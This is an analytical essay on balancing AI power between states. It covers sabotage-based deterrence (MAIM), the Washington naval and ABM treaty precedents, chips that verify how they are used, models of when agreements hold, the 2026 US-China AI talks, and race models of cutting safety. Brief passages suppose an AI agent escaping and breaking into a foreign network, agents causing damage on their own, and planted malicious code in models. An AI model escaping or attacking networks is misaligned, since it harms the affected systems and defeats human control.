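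Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make states accept inspection. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs inspectors to detect. A state could instead threaten to punish the refusal of inspection, which it can see without inspectors. But the threat would then have to cover ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and the other state would have good reason to resist what looks like blackmail.

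### What would survive an attack?

Destroying a building doesn't destroy the algorithms developed in it, and engineers can copy a model's weights (its trained parameters) to another site. If sabotage corrupts a training run, they can go back to the last good version. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware could be harder to disable with one attack because it is spread over many sites and varies between them. Engineers could also stop an attack by switching off the power.

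Abecassis has seen similar results in exercises where participants play the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both down but in his experience has never stopped either. The sample is small, and the results depend on what the organisers and players assume about sabotage. But Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

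Hendrycks and Khoja stress that recovery could be slow. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and they think powerful states could block its supply chains for months or years. Delaney adds that a saboteur could plant malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so. If the government then couldn't trust the model with military tasks, extra copies wouldn't help.

Sabotage can also preserve a balance without ending a project, if it delays the leader by about as long as its lead. If the United States is seven months ahead, an eight-month delay would put it behind, provided that China's project continued undisturbed. If the United States retaliated and caused an equal delay, it would keep its seven-month lead. The gap in chips would be much harder to remove. The United States has about seven times as much recent computing power as China, so it would have to lose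 roughly 86% of it to fall to China's level.

Projects may also become harder to find. The reader who commented on Delaney's essay assumes that training becomes about three times more efficient every year. After five years, a run that once cost a billion dollars would cost

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{3^5} \approx 4 \text{ million dollars}.$$

The best models of that time would presumably still cost much more. But if the cheaper run were enough to start a recursion, a state could hide it in an ordinary-looking building. MAIM would then stop working, no matter how firm the threats were.

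### Could a state finish before its rivals responded?

A state that expects sabotage might also hurry to reach superintelligence before its rivals attack. According to Mazarr, it could then use the superintelligence to block the attack.

How serious this problem is depends on how fast a recursion runs. MIRI notes that some people think it could run too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

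Even a few months could be too short for the gradual escalation that they recommend. If a government tries four kinds of sabotage and needs a month to carry out and assess each one, a rival whose research is running at ten times normal speed will make 40 months' worth of ordinary progress in the meantime. A government that expected this would be tempted to start with a severe attack, and the plan to escalate gradually would no longer limit the conflict.

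Mazarr doesn't expect a sprint to succeed. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, and that turning discoveries into products and weapons will take years. If he is right, rivals will have time to respond but much less reason to, because no single advance will leave them helpless. Delaney observes that if progress is too fast, it may catch China off guard, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. MAIM is most useful between these cases, when a breakaway takes months or a few years.

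### Would the threat itself make war more likely?

Rehman and colleagues fear that each side would study the other's AI with an intensity close to paranoia. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is making a bid, and that spies raise the alarm in 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is real is then

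$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.16.$$

About five alarms in six would be false. A government could reduce the damage from false alarms by responding with more spying, which the lower steps of the escalation ladder allow. It would be less free to do this if it had publicly promised to attack.

Sabotage could also bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same kind of threat to show that vague warnings can deter, but if such threats work, they could also deter China from sabotaging an American data centre. A missile strike would be riskier still. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States would know was conventionally armed, so American officers might mistake a strike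 for the start of a nuclear attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. A frightened state may attack whether or not anybody has written a theory of deterrence. They say agreed warnings and limited responses would at least make a panicked attack less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the incentive to attack would exist even without a public doctrine, but such a doctrine can make an attack more likely. Governments now treat training a large model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change, and they welcome greater acceptance of sabotage in self-defence. While the present norms last, a leader who receives a doubtful warning has one more reason not to act on it.

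### What do the events of 2026 show?

Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the Gulf showed that a government can hit such buildings without nuclear weapons. It is much weaker evidence that an attack could stop a leading AI project, because Iran was not trying to stop one.

The year's evidence on whether states can monitor a rival's AI is mixed. American testers can study many leading Chinese models closely because the weights are public. China has no such access to the strongest American models, though it probably worries more about an American breakaway than the United States does about a Chinese one. Distillation wouldn't let China monitor the unreleased systems that a rival would most want to know about, or interrupt their training.

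In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", meaning that well-resourced states could get at the laboratories' information. If security has tightened since then, spying and sabotage would both be harder. One policy Delaney lists for people who prefer MAIM to an American race is to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and stop it without missiles. But a weakness that lets in Chinese intelligence could also let in criminals, which conflicts with the aim of Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

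AI agents could also make it harder to recognise sabotage. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, alarmed some observers early in the year, and Mazarr mentions it as a possible sign of worse problems ahead. If agents start to cause damage on their own, a government whose data centre fails will have to work out whether the cause was an accident, a malfunctioning AI or a foreign attack.

### Later versions

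Some later proposals keep the threat but give more states control over it. One of them, multi-sovereign deterrence, would create an international organisation to bring most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few remote, monitored sites. The organisation could restrict access for a member that broke the rules. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could also vote to switch a facility off, and a state with the means could still bomb it as a last resort.

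This would fix some of MAIM's weaknesses. Inspectors would know what the chips were doing, and smaller states would have a say in when to stop a project. A great power could not protect its own project just by persuading half of the members to side with it. But the United States and China would first have to give up control of their most valuable chips. Supporters hope that European governments could press them to join by announcing in advance what they would not tolerate. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, but they would struggle to convince Washington that they would use force over an American data centre.

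Other proposals do without threats of sabotage. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would also watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller likewise draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

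Resilience makes an attack less attractive, but it also protects a state that really is trying to break away. Mazarr can accept this because he doesn't expect a sudden breakaway. Someone who does expect one, and fears it more than a mistaken attack, should prefer the vulnerability that MAIM requires.

### When would the threat deter?

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues argue that even a credible threat might fail, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. To see when this is true, suppose that success would be worth $G$ more to a state than holding back, that trying costs $C$, and that sabotage stops the attempt with probability $q$. A state that is stopped ends up where it would have been had it held back, except that it has wasted $C$ and may suffer an additional punishment $P$. Trying is then worth

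$$(1-q)G - C - qP$$

more than holding back. The threat deters if this is negative, which means that

$$q > \frac{G-C}{G+P}.$$

With a cost of 1, the required chance of successful sabotage is:

| Gain from success | No further punishment | Further punishment of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 27% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% |
| 20 | 95% | 63% |

To deter a state without further punishment, sabotage would have to be extremely reliable, and the cyberattacks and covert operations at the lower end of the escalation ladder probably aren't. Adding punishment makes deterrence much easier but brings the two states closer to war. MIRI similarly argues that if sabotage only delays a project, the threat probably has to extend to targets outside AI.

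A safer way to strengthen the threat is to reduce what a government gains by succeeding rather than holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to aim their threats at the riskiest research, so that a government can still develop AI by slower methods. This might reduce the gain from 10 to 5. But the gain might rise to 20 if the government expects its rival to win should it hold back.

A threat of limited sabotage is therefore most likely to deter a breakaway that would take many months, need large facilities that rivals can watch, and offer only a modest gain over slower progress. The state making the threat also has to restrain its own project. If China sabotaged American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would have strong reasons to keep going and to retaliate.

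## Can states fix a balance by agreement and check that it holds?

Two rivals could agree to limit their AI projects instead of threatening each other's. Each would need a way to verify that the other was complying. They would also have to decide what to limit, and past governments have made very different choices. In 1922 five naval powers fixed the relative size of their fleets. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union left their missile forces unequal and agreed to build only limited defenses against each other's missiles.

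### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, while France and Italy could have 175,000 each. The United States, Britain and Japan scrapped many ships to meet these limits and agreed, with a few exceptions, to start no new battleships for ten years.

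Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage rather than 60%. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 50% stronger than the defender's to win, as David Evans and Mark Peattie explain in *Kaigun* (1997), a history of the Japanese navy. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's at the 70% ratio, so an attack should fail, but 67% stronger at 60%, so an attack might succeed. Japan accepted the lower figure after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also knew that Japan would lose an unlimited building race. A state that is behind may accept an unequal ratio if it expects to fall further behind without an agreement.

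The navies then competed in whatever the treaty left open. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and all five navies soon built cruisers of about that size. In 1930 the three largest agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. By then, the United States and Japan had converted some of the capital ships they would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers, the type that later made battleships obsolete. The treaty capped carriers as well, but the negotiators had argued mostly about battleships.

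The treaty had no inspectors. Governments relied on declarations, naval attachés, and the difficulty of hiding a battleship during the years it took to build one. These methods worked better for counting ships than for checking their weight, and several Japanese cruisers were well over the limit.

Japan left because it no longer accepted the ratio. Many of its officers had always thought the 60% ratio humiliating and dangerous, and they gained influence after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. For years the United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so the actual gap was smaller than the permitted one, but in 1934 Congress authorised building up to the limit. Japan demanded equality, the United States and Britain refused, and Japan gave notice that December that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then began building battleships nearly twice as heavy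 as the treaty's maximum of 35,000 tons.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles rather than making them equal. If one side could shoot down the few missiles that survived its first strike, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other would have to build more missiles to get through. The two governments therefore agreed to limit their missile defences to a size that could not stop a full-scale attack. Each could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and they cut this to one site in 1974.

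A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers and left the Soviet Union with more than the United States. It did not limit warheads per missile, and both sides then fitted several to each, much as the navies had gone on to build cruisers.

Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each checked the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. The negotiators had agreed to discuss limits on any future missile defences based on different physical principles, but in 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted defences in space, claimed that the treaty already allowed it to develop and test such systems. Either side could withdraw at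 six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002 because it wanted protection against smaller states.

The treaty lasted 30 years, about twice as long as the naval limits. Two cases are too few to show that keeping both sides vulnerable works better than fixing a ratio, and the Soviet Union dissolved before the treaty ended. But neither side had to accept a lower rank than the other, so the treaty avoided the grievance that led Japan to abandon the naval limits.

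### Chips that could prove how they are used

Satellites can find a data centre but can't see what its chips are computing. Inspectors inside could learn more, but they might also steal secrets. To address this, Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, and all data and instructions going in or out would pass through the second chip.

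The guarantee processor would use a secret key to sign statements about what the AI chip had done. Processors across a data centre could combine their records into a single claim, for example that a training run used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If anyone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase the key and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

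In a stricter version, the processors would also enforce rules. A chip might block the training of models above a certain size unless they passed safety tests. States would change the rules by jointly signing a software update. Updates might be due every three months, for example, and a chip that missed one would stop working.

The stricter version could ease the commitment problem, in which a state that is gaining power can't credibly promise not to use it later. A government can't escape rules built into its chips just by changing its mind. It could start making unrestricted chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that this would be gradual and would give others a chance to react. No state currently has its own complete supply chain for the most advanced chips.

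Both governments would have to trust the device, but each would worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in it. They could design it together and make each side justify every choice. Or they could pass everything through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device whenever the outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think states could accept the extra cost, even if the security overhead rose from 5% to 10%.

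When Petrie and colleagues described the idea in April 2025, some chips could already encrypt their work and prove a few things about it, but the full device did not exist. The researchers were confident that some version was feasible, though early versions might have to compromise on security.

Chips made before the agreement would also lack the device, though their share of the total would shrink quickly. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every nine months and every new chip had a guarantee processor, the old ones would make up a sixteenth of the total after three years. But better algorithms would let people do more with the old chips. If training became three times more efficient each year, they could do 27 times as much useful training after three years as they can today.

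### Would inspectors catch tampered chips?

A state might secretly alter chips during manufacture so that they gave false reports. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take a random 1 in 1,000 of the finished devices and test them thoroughly, partly by imaging them in great detail to check that they match the approved design. If $n$ devices are compromised and the inspectors test a share $p$ of all devices, the chance that they test at least one compromised device is

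$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 1,000 compromised devices this is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The chance depends heavily on how many chips the cheat needs:

| Compromised chips | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Sampling should work well against a state training a large model in secret, because that would take many thousands of chips. But it would do almost nothing to stop the theft of a model, since one compromised device might be enough, according to Aarne and Petrie.

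The calculation assumes that a thorough test always reveals tampering. If it revealed tampering only half the time, the chance of detecting an altered batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to 39%. Testing at the factory also can't reveal what happens to chips later. A state could claim a shipment had gone missing and install the chips in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also have inspectors watch the factories and keep a register of chips and data centres, while intelligence agencies looked for secret projects. They would assign finished chips to customers at random, so that a cheat could not be sure of receiving the batch it had altered.

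### What could states agree to limit?

Aarne and Petrie list several ways to uphold a balance of power guarantee, the promise that AI will not greatly change states' relative power. Of these, limits on the size of models or the computation used to train them are most like the limits on battleships. Chips with guarantee processors could report these amounts or block training that exceeds the limits.

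A cap on computation would leave states free to compete on algorithms, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left them free to compete on cruisers. With training efficiency tripling each year, states would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year just to hold the best models at the same level. They would also have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, which companies have strong reasons to keep secret. If one side's algorithms improved faster, its models would become more capable than the other's even under identical caps.

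A cap on the total computing power in each country's data centres would slow the search for better algorithms, and states could check it without any new hardware. They would still have to agree on the numbers, and the naval treaty is a discouraging precedent. A cap at today's ratio of about seven to one would preserve American preponderance, while an equal cap would require the United States to stop building or even scrap chips. If the American stock stood still and China's doubled every nine months, China would catch up in about 25 months. Aarne and Petrie don't suggest a ratio and acknowledge that states could find it hard to agree on one.

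Caps on what models can do would come closer to what governments care about. The chips could test a model during training and stop if its score crossed a threshold. States could still rig the tests or hold unequal numbers of chips, and Petrie and colleagues add that it would be hard to list every worrying ability in advance.

Shared access would help the follower without slowing the leader. Guarantee processors would let China run an American model privately on its own chips, but not copy the model or remove its safeguards. The United States could not take the model back. In principle, the chips could also block the leader from using a new model until the leader had shared it, though this would probably require a third party that both sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely enforce sharing in other ways. The leader could charge a market price for access.

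Even so, the follower would depend on the leader for each new model. It could use the model but not study how to build the next one. Its army also might not trust a rival's model with war plans, even if its use of the model were private.

With a mutual veto, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI hardware by refusing to renew the licence the chips need to operate. A narrower veto would cover only training runs that went beyond all previous ones. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use a veto often. It would mainly give a lagging state leverage when asking the leader to slow down or share its technology. They compare it to a less explosive form of MAIM, and switching off a data centre would be better than bombing it.

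However, a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism could use its veto to shut down its rival's AI by refusing to renew the rival's licences. One remedy is to let a single state extend the existing rules whenever negotiations over new ones fail. But a state could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. It would be safer to apply the veto only to chips used for research, so that it couldn't shut down the AI used by hospitals and power grids.

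States could also limit their armed forces directly, such as by promising not to build huge numbers of drones. Other states could check this fairly easily without special chips, provided that AI adds to military power only through new equipment. But AI might also improve an army's strategy, cyberattacks or propaganda without any new equipment, and a country might be able to convert a large fleet of civilian drones to military use.

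Aarne and Petrie also consider moving all frontier development into a joint international project, which would go well beyond limiting separate national ones.

Capping total computing power while also limiting training seems the most practical way to slow a leader, because other states could check both. This would gain time but would not fix a balance for long while algorithms kept improving.

### Letting the leader advance

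A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader keep its lead as long as its AI does not threaten other states' independence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was a narrow promise of this kind, because it protected only nuclear deterrents. A broader guarantee would also rule out powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons, which would protect countries without nuclear arms. Aarne and Petrie imagine drones whose AI verifiably refuses to join offensive operations, though they call this one of their most speculative ideas. Even defining an attack would be hard, since a government may call a strike on an enemy's missile base defensive.

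Leaders prefer this kind of guarantee because it lets them keep most of the economic benefits of their lead. Laggards fear that they will have to bargain from a weak position over a later weapon that the guarantee doesn't cover. The gap could grow quickly. If two economies start equal and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be almost twice as large after ten years. A right to withdraw at six months' notice would make the guarantee even less reassuring.

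Rules built into chips could help. If nobody could change them without the lagging state's signature, that state would keep some say after falling behind, and it might then accept a sovereignty guarantee. But the rules must be precise enough for a machine to check, like a limit on computation, which rules out a promise not to discover a new way of finding submarines. Aarne and Petrie suggest that monitoring a country's research might become less impossible if AI systems on such chips did most of it. Few governments would welcome that much scrutiny.

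### When would states keep the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would do better by keeping an agreement than by secretly breaking it. Keeping the agreement is worth 1. If a state breaks it, the other eventually finds out and both start to race. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability $r$. If it doesn't, the state that cheated first wins with probability $w$. Winning is worth $V$, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. A state therefore keeps the agreement if

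$$V(1-r)w < 1.$$

In their main example, winning is worth at most 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. They base the 10% figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They assume the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. The agreement then holds as long as a state that cheats has less than a 74% chance of winning.

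Other values give quite different results:

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | The agreement holds if the cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

Aarne and Petrie justify valuing winning at 1.5 by assuming that a state would gain fairly little from resources beyond what it already has. A government that valued every extra resource equally would value winning at between 2 and 10. At 5, it would cheat even if it expected to lose three times out of four.

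If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, a state is better off not cheating even if it is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at $1/V$, where $V$ is the value of winning, but their own inequality gives $1-1/V$. When $V$ is 1.5, the threshold is therefore 33% rather than 67%, which makes cooperation easier than their formula implies. They also concede that a state with a very safe lead could slow down to reduce the risk, which might make cheating attractive again.

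The model also makes agreements look too stable by assigning the same value, 0, to losing to a rival and to everyone dying. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead, the threshold in the main example falls from 74% to 61%.

Quick detection keeps a cheating state's chance of winning close to even, because its rival can start racing almost at once. But if the chips only report what they do, both states still have large amounts of unrestricted computing power, and the race could begin very suddenly. Rules built into the chips would prevent a state from suddenly leaving the agreement. However, a state that found a way around them could pull far ahead while its rival's chips still enforced them.

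The model gives less reason to expect that a leader would sign in the first place. Aarne and Petrie say that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might join. But with the values in their main example, racing is worth $1.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.08$ to such a state, slightly more than the agreement. It would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the other state offered concessions worth at least 0.08. The second condition doesn't seem hard to meet, but the laggard would have to make concessions to get an agreement that already left it behind.

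### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese diplomacy has been much more modest. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House and China's State Council then published very similar statements after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement used the usual term.

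Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that the statements did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

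On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two governments, at their next meeting, to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

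Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Rediff (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control.

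It is also unclear what human involvement would require. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer commitment that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

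A further round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Military contacts grew too. US and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes both meetings.

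In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) describes the September steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and help rivals communicate and become less opaque to each other. She argues that they are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI, don't change the balance between the two countries, and can't be verified or enforced. The Shenzhen agreement may eventually restrain how armies use AI, but it doesn't limit how capable that AI can be.

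Such measures can still make war less likely. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese network, a quick warning could stop China from treating the accident as sabotage. But China would have to believe the warning, and the channel gives it no way to check. The channel may help most with mistakes that neither side has a reason to lie about.

The United States has kept trying to widen its lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Four days later, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead and that the agreement on military AI would not affect this competition (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations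 for safety purposes", but also repeated his slogan about whoever wins AI. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a government that believed the slogan would value winning highly and be hard to hold to any agreement.

The Korea Times reports that on 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China but insisted on "a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific". He was speaking about the region, not AI in particular. Insisting on a favourable balance rather than an equal one would not by itself rule out a treaty, since Japan signed the 1922 naval treaty even though its ratio favoured the United States. But a treaty would need numbers, and the two governments' published statements on AI contain none.

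## Do evenly matched rivals take more risks with their own AI?

Unless an agreement limits them, states with similar AI have to keep improving it to stay level. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power, so each state may cut it to avoid falling behind. If one of them loses control of its AI, even the states that were careful suffer. A close balance could therefore prevent domination and war but still make an AI catastrophe more likely. This is the most serious objection to treating balance as a safety goal.

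In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger describe "unsafe development races" and note that two competing teams may divert resources from safety even when both understand the danger. Researchers have mostly used game theory to study whether evenly matched teams are more tempted to do this than unequal ones.

### How a lead affects the leader's caution

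In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

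Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below $s-\Delta$. Winning would then be worth about $s-\Delta$ to the follower, while staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. The follower therefore overtakes if

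$$s-\Delta > (1-e)s, \quad\text{which means that}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can be as careful as $\Delta/e$ without losing its place, or completely careful if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. A lead of 0.1 means that the follower would have to accept an extra 10 percentage points of risk to draw level. The chance of disaster is then:

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
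|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Two equal teams abandon safety altogether, even if they only slightly dislike each other. At any level of safety, either team can win for certain by being slightly less careful than the other. They keep undercutting each other until neither takes any precautions, whereas a clear lead for one team removes this pressure.

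Reducing enmity also helps, and teams could do so by sharing the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by the winner to give part of its gains to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the losers value those causes as much as they would value winning, enmity falls by half. With a lead of 0.1 and an initial enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 90% to 80%. Bova and his co-authors had companies in mind and acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. A promise by the United States to share its gains with China would have the same weakness.

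### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. With $\mu=1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
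|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger partly because they make a close race more likely. The average gap between the two best teams is a third of $\mu$ with two teams and a sixth with five. A team with many rivals also has less reason to be careful, because its safety level matters only if it wins.

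Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build advanced AI.

Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own, because some learn that they have a comfortable lead. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With $\mu=5$ and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

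If the model is right, public rankings that place Chinese AI systems several months behind American ones could make the race more dangerous. But not knowing how far along a rival is can also push a state to hurry. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany might build one first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

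### What if luck also matters?

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest in which the weaker state sometimes gets lucky. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

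$$P_1 = \frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1)+\exp(m k_2)}.$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is 0.1 ahead after subtracting safety wins 60% of the time if $m$ is 4 and 88% if $m$ is 20.

Applying this formula to two states with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capability gives the following chances of disaster:

| Lead in capability | Best score always wins | $m = 20$ | $m = 4$ |
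|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 88% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 59% | 39% |

Parity is still the most dangerous case, but a lead reduces the danger much less when luck plays a large part. A lead of 0.5 halves the danger if the best score always wins. If $m$ is 4, it reduces the danger by only about a fifth, and a lead of 0.1 makes almost no difference.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one than when researchers must still search widely for an idea that works. AI companies currently make much of their progress by applying more computing power to known methods, which suggests a fairly decisive race. If superintelligence requires an unpredictable discovery, a small lead will matter less.

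In the same model, two equally capable states each choose a safety level of

$$s = \frac{2}{m e},$$

or full safety if this is above 1. When $m$ is 20, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 raises safety from 0.1 to 0.5. When $m$ is 4, the same reduction takes the states from a 50% risk to none. This gives defenders of balance a good reply. Enmity in these models measures how bad it would be to lose, and losing is less bad for a state that would remain independent anyway. China has less reason to take desperate risks if its nuclear deterrent will survive an American victory in the AI race. Preserving mutual vulnerability could therefore make rivals more careful, even though parity in AI itself makes them less careful.

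However, this reply is weakest if AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, which is when people most want a balance. A state that lost the race might then lose its independence, so enmity would be close to 1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close, but the first effect is usually stronger. Secrecy also makes it harder for states to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

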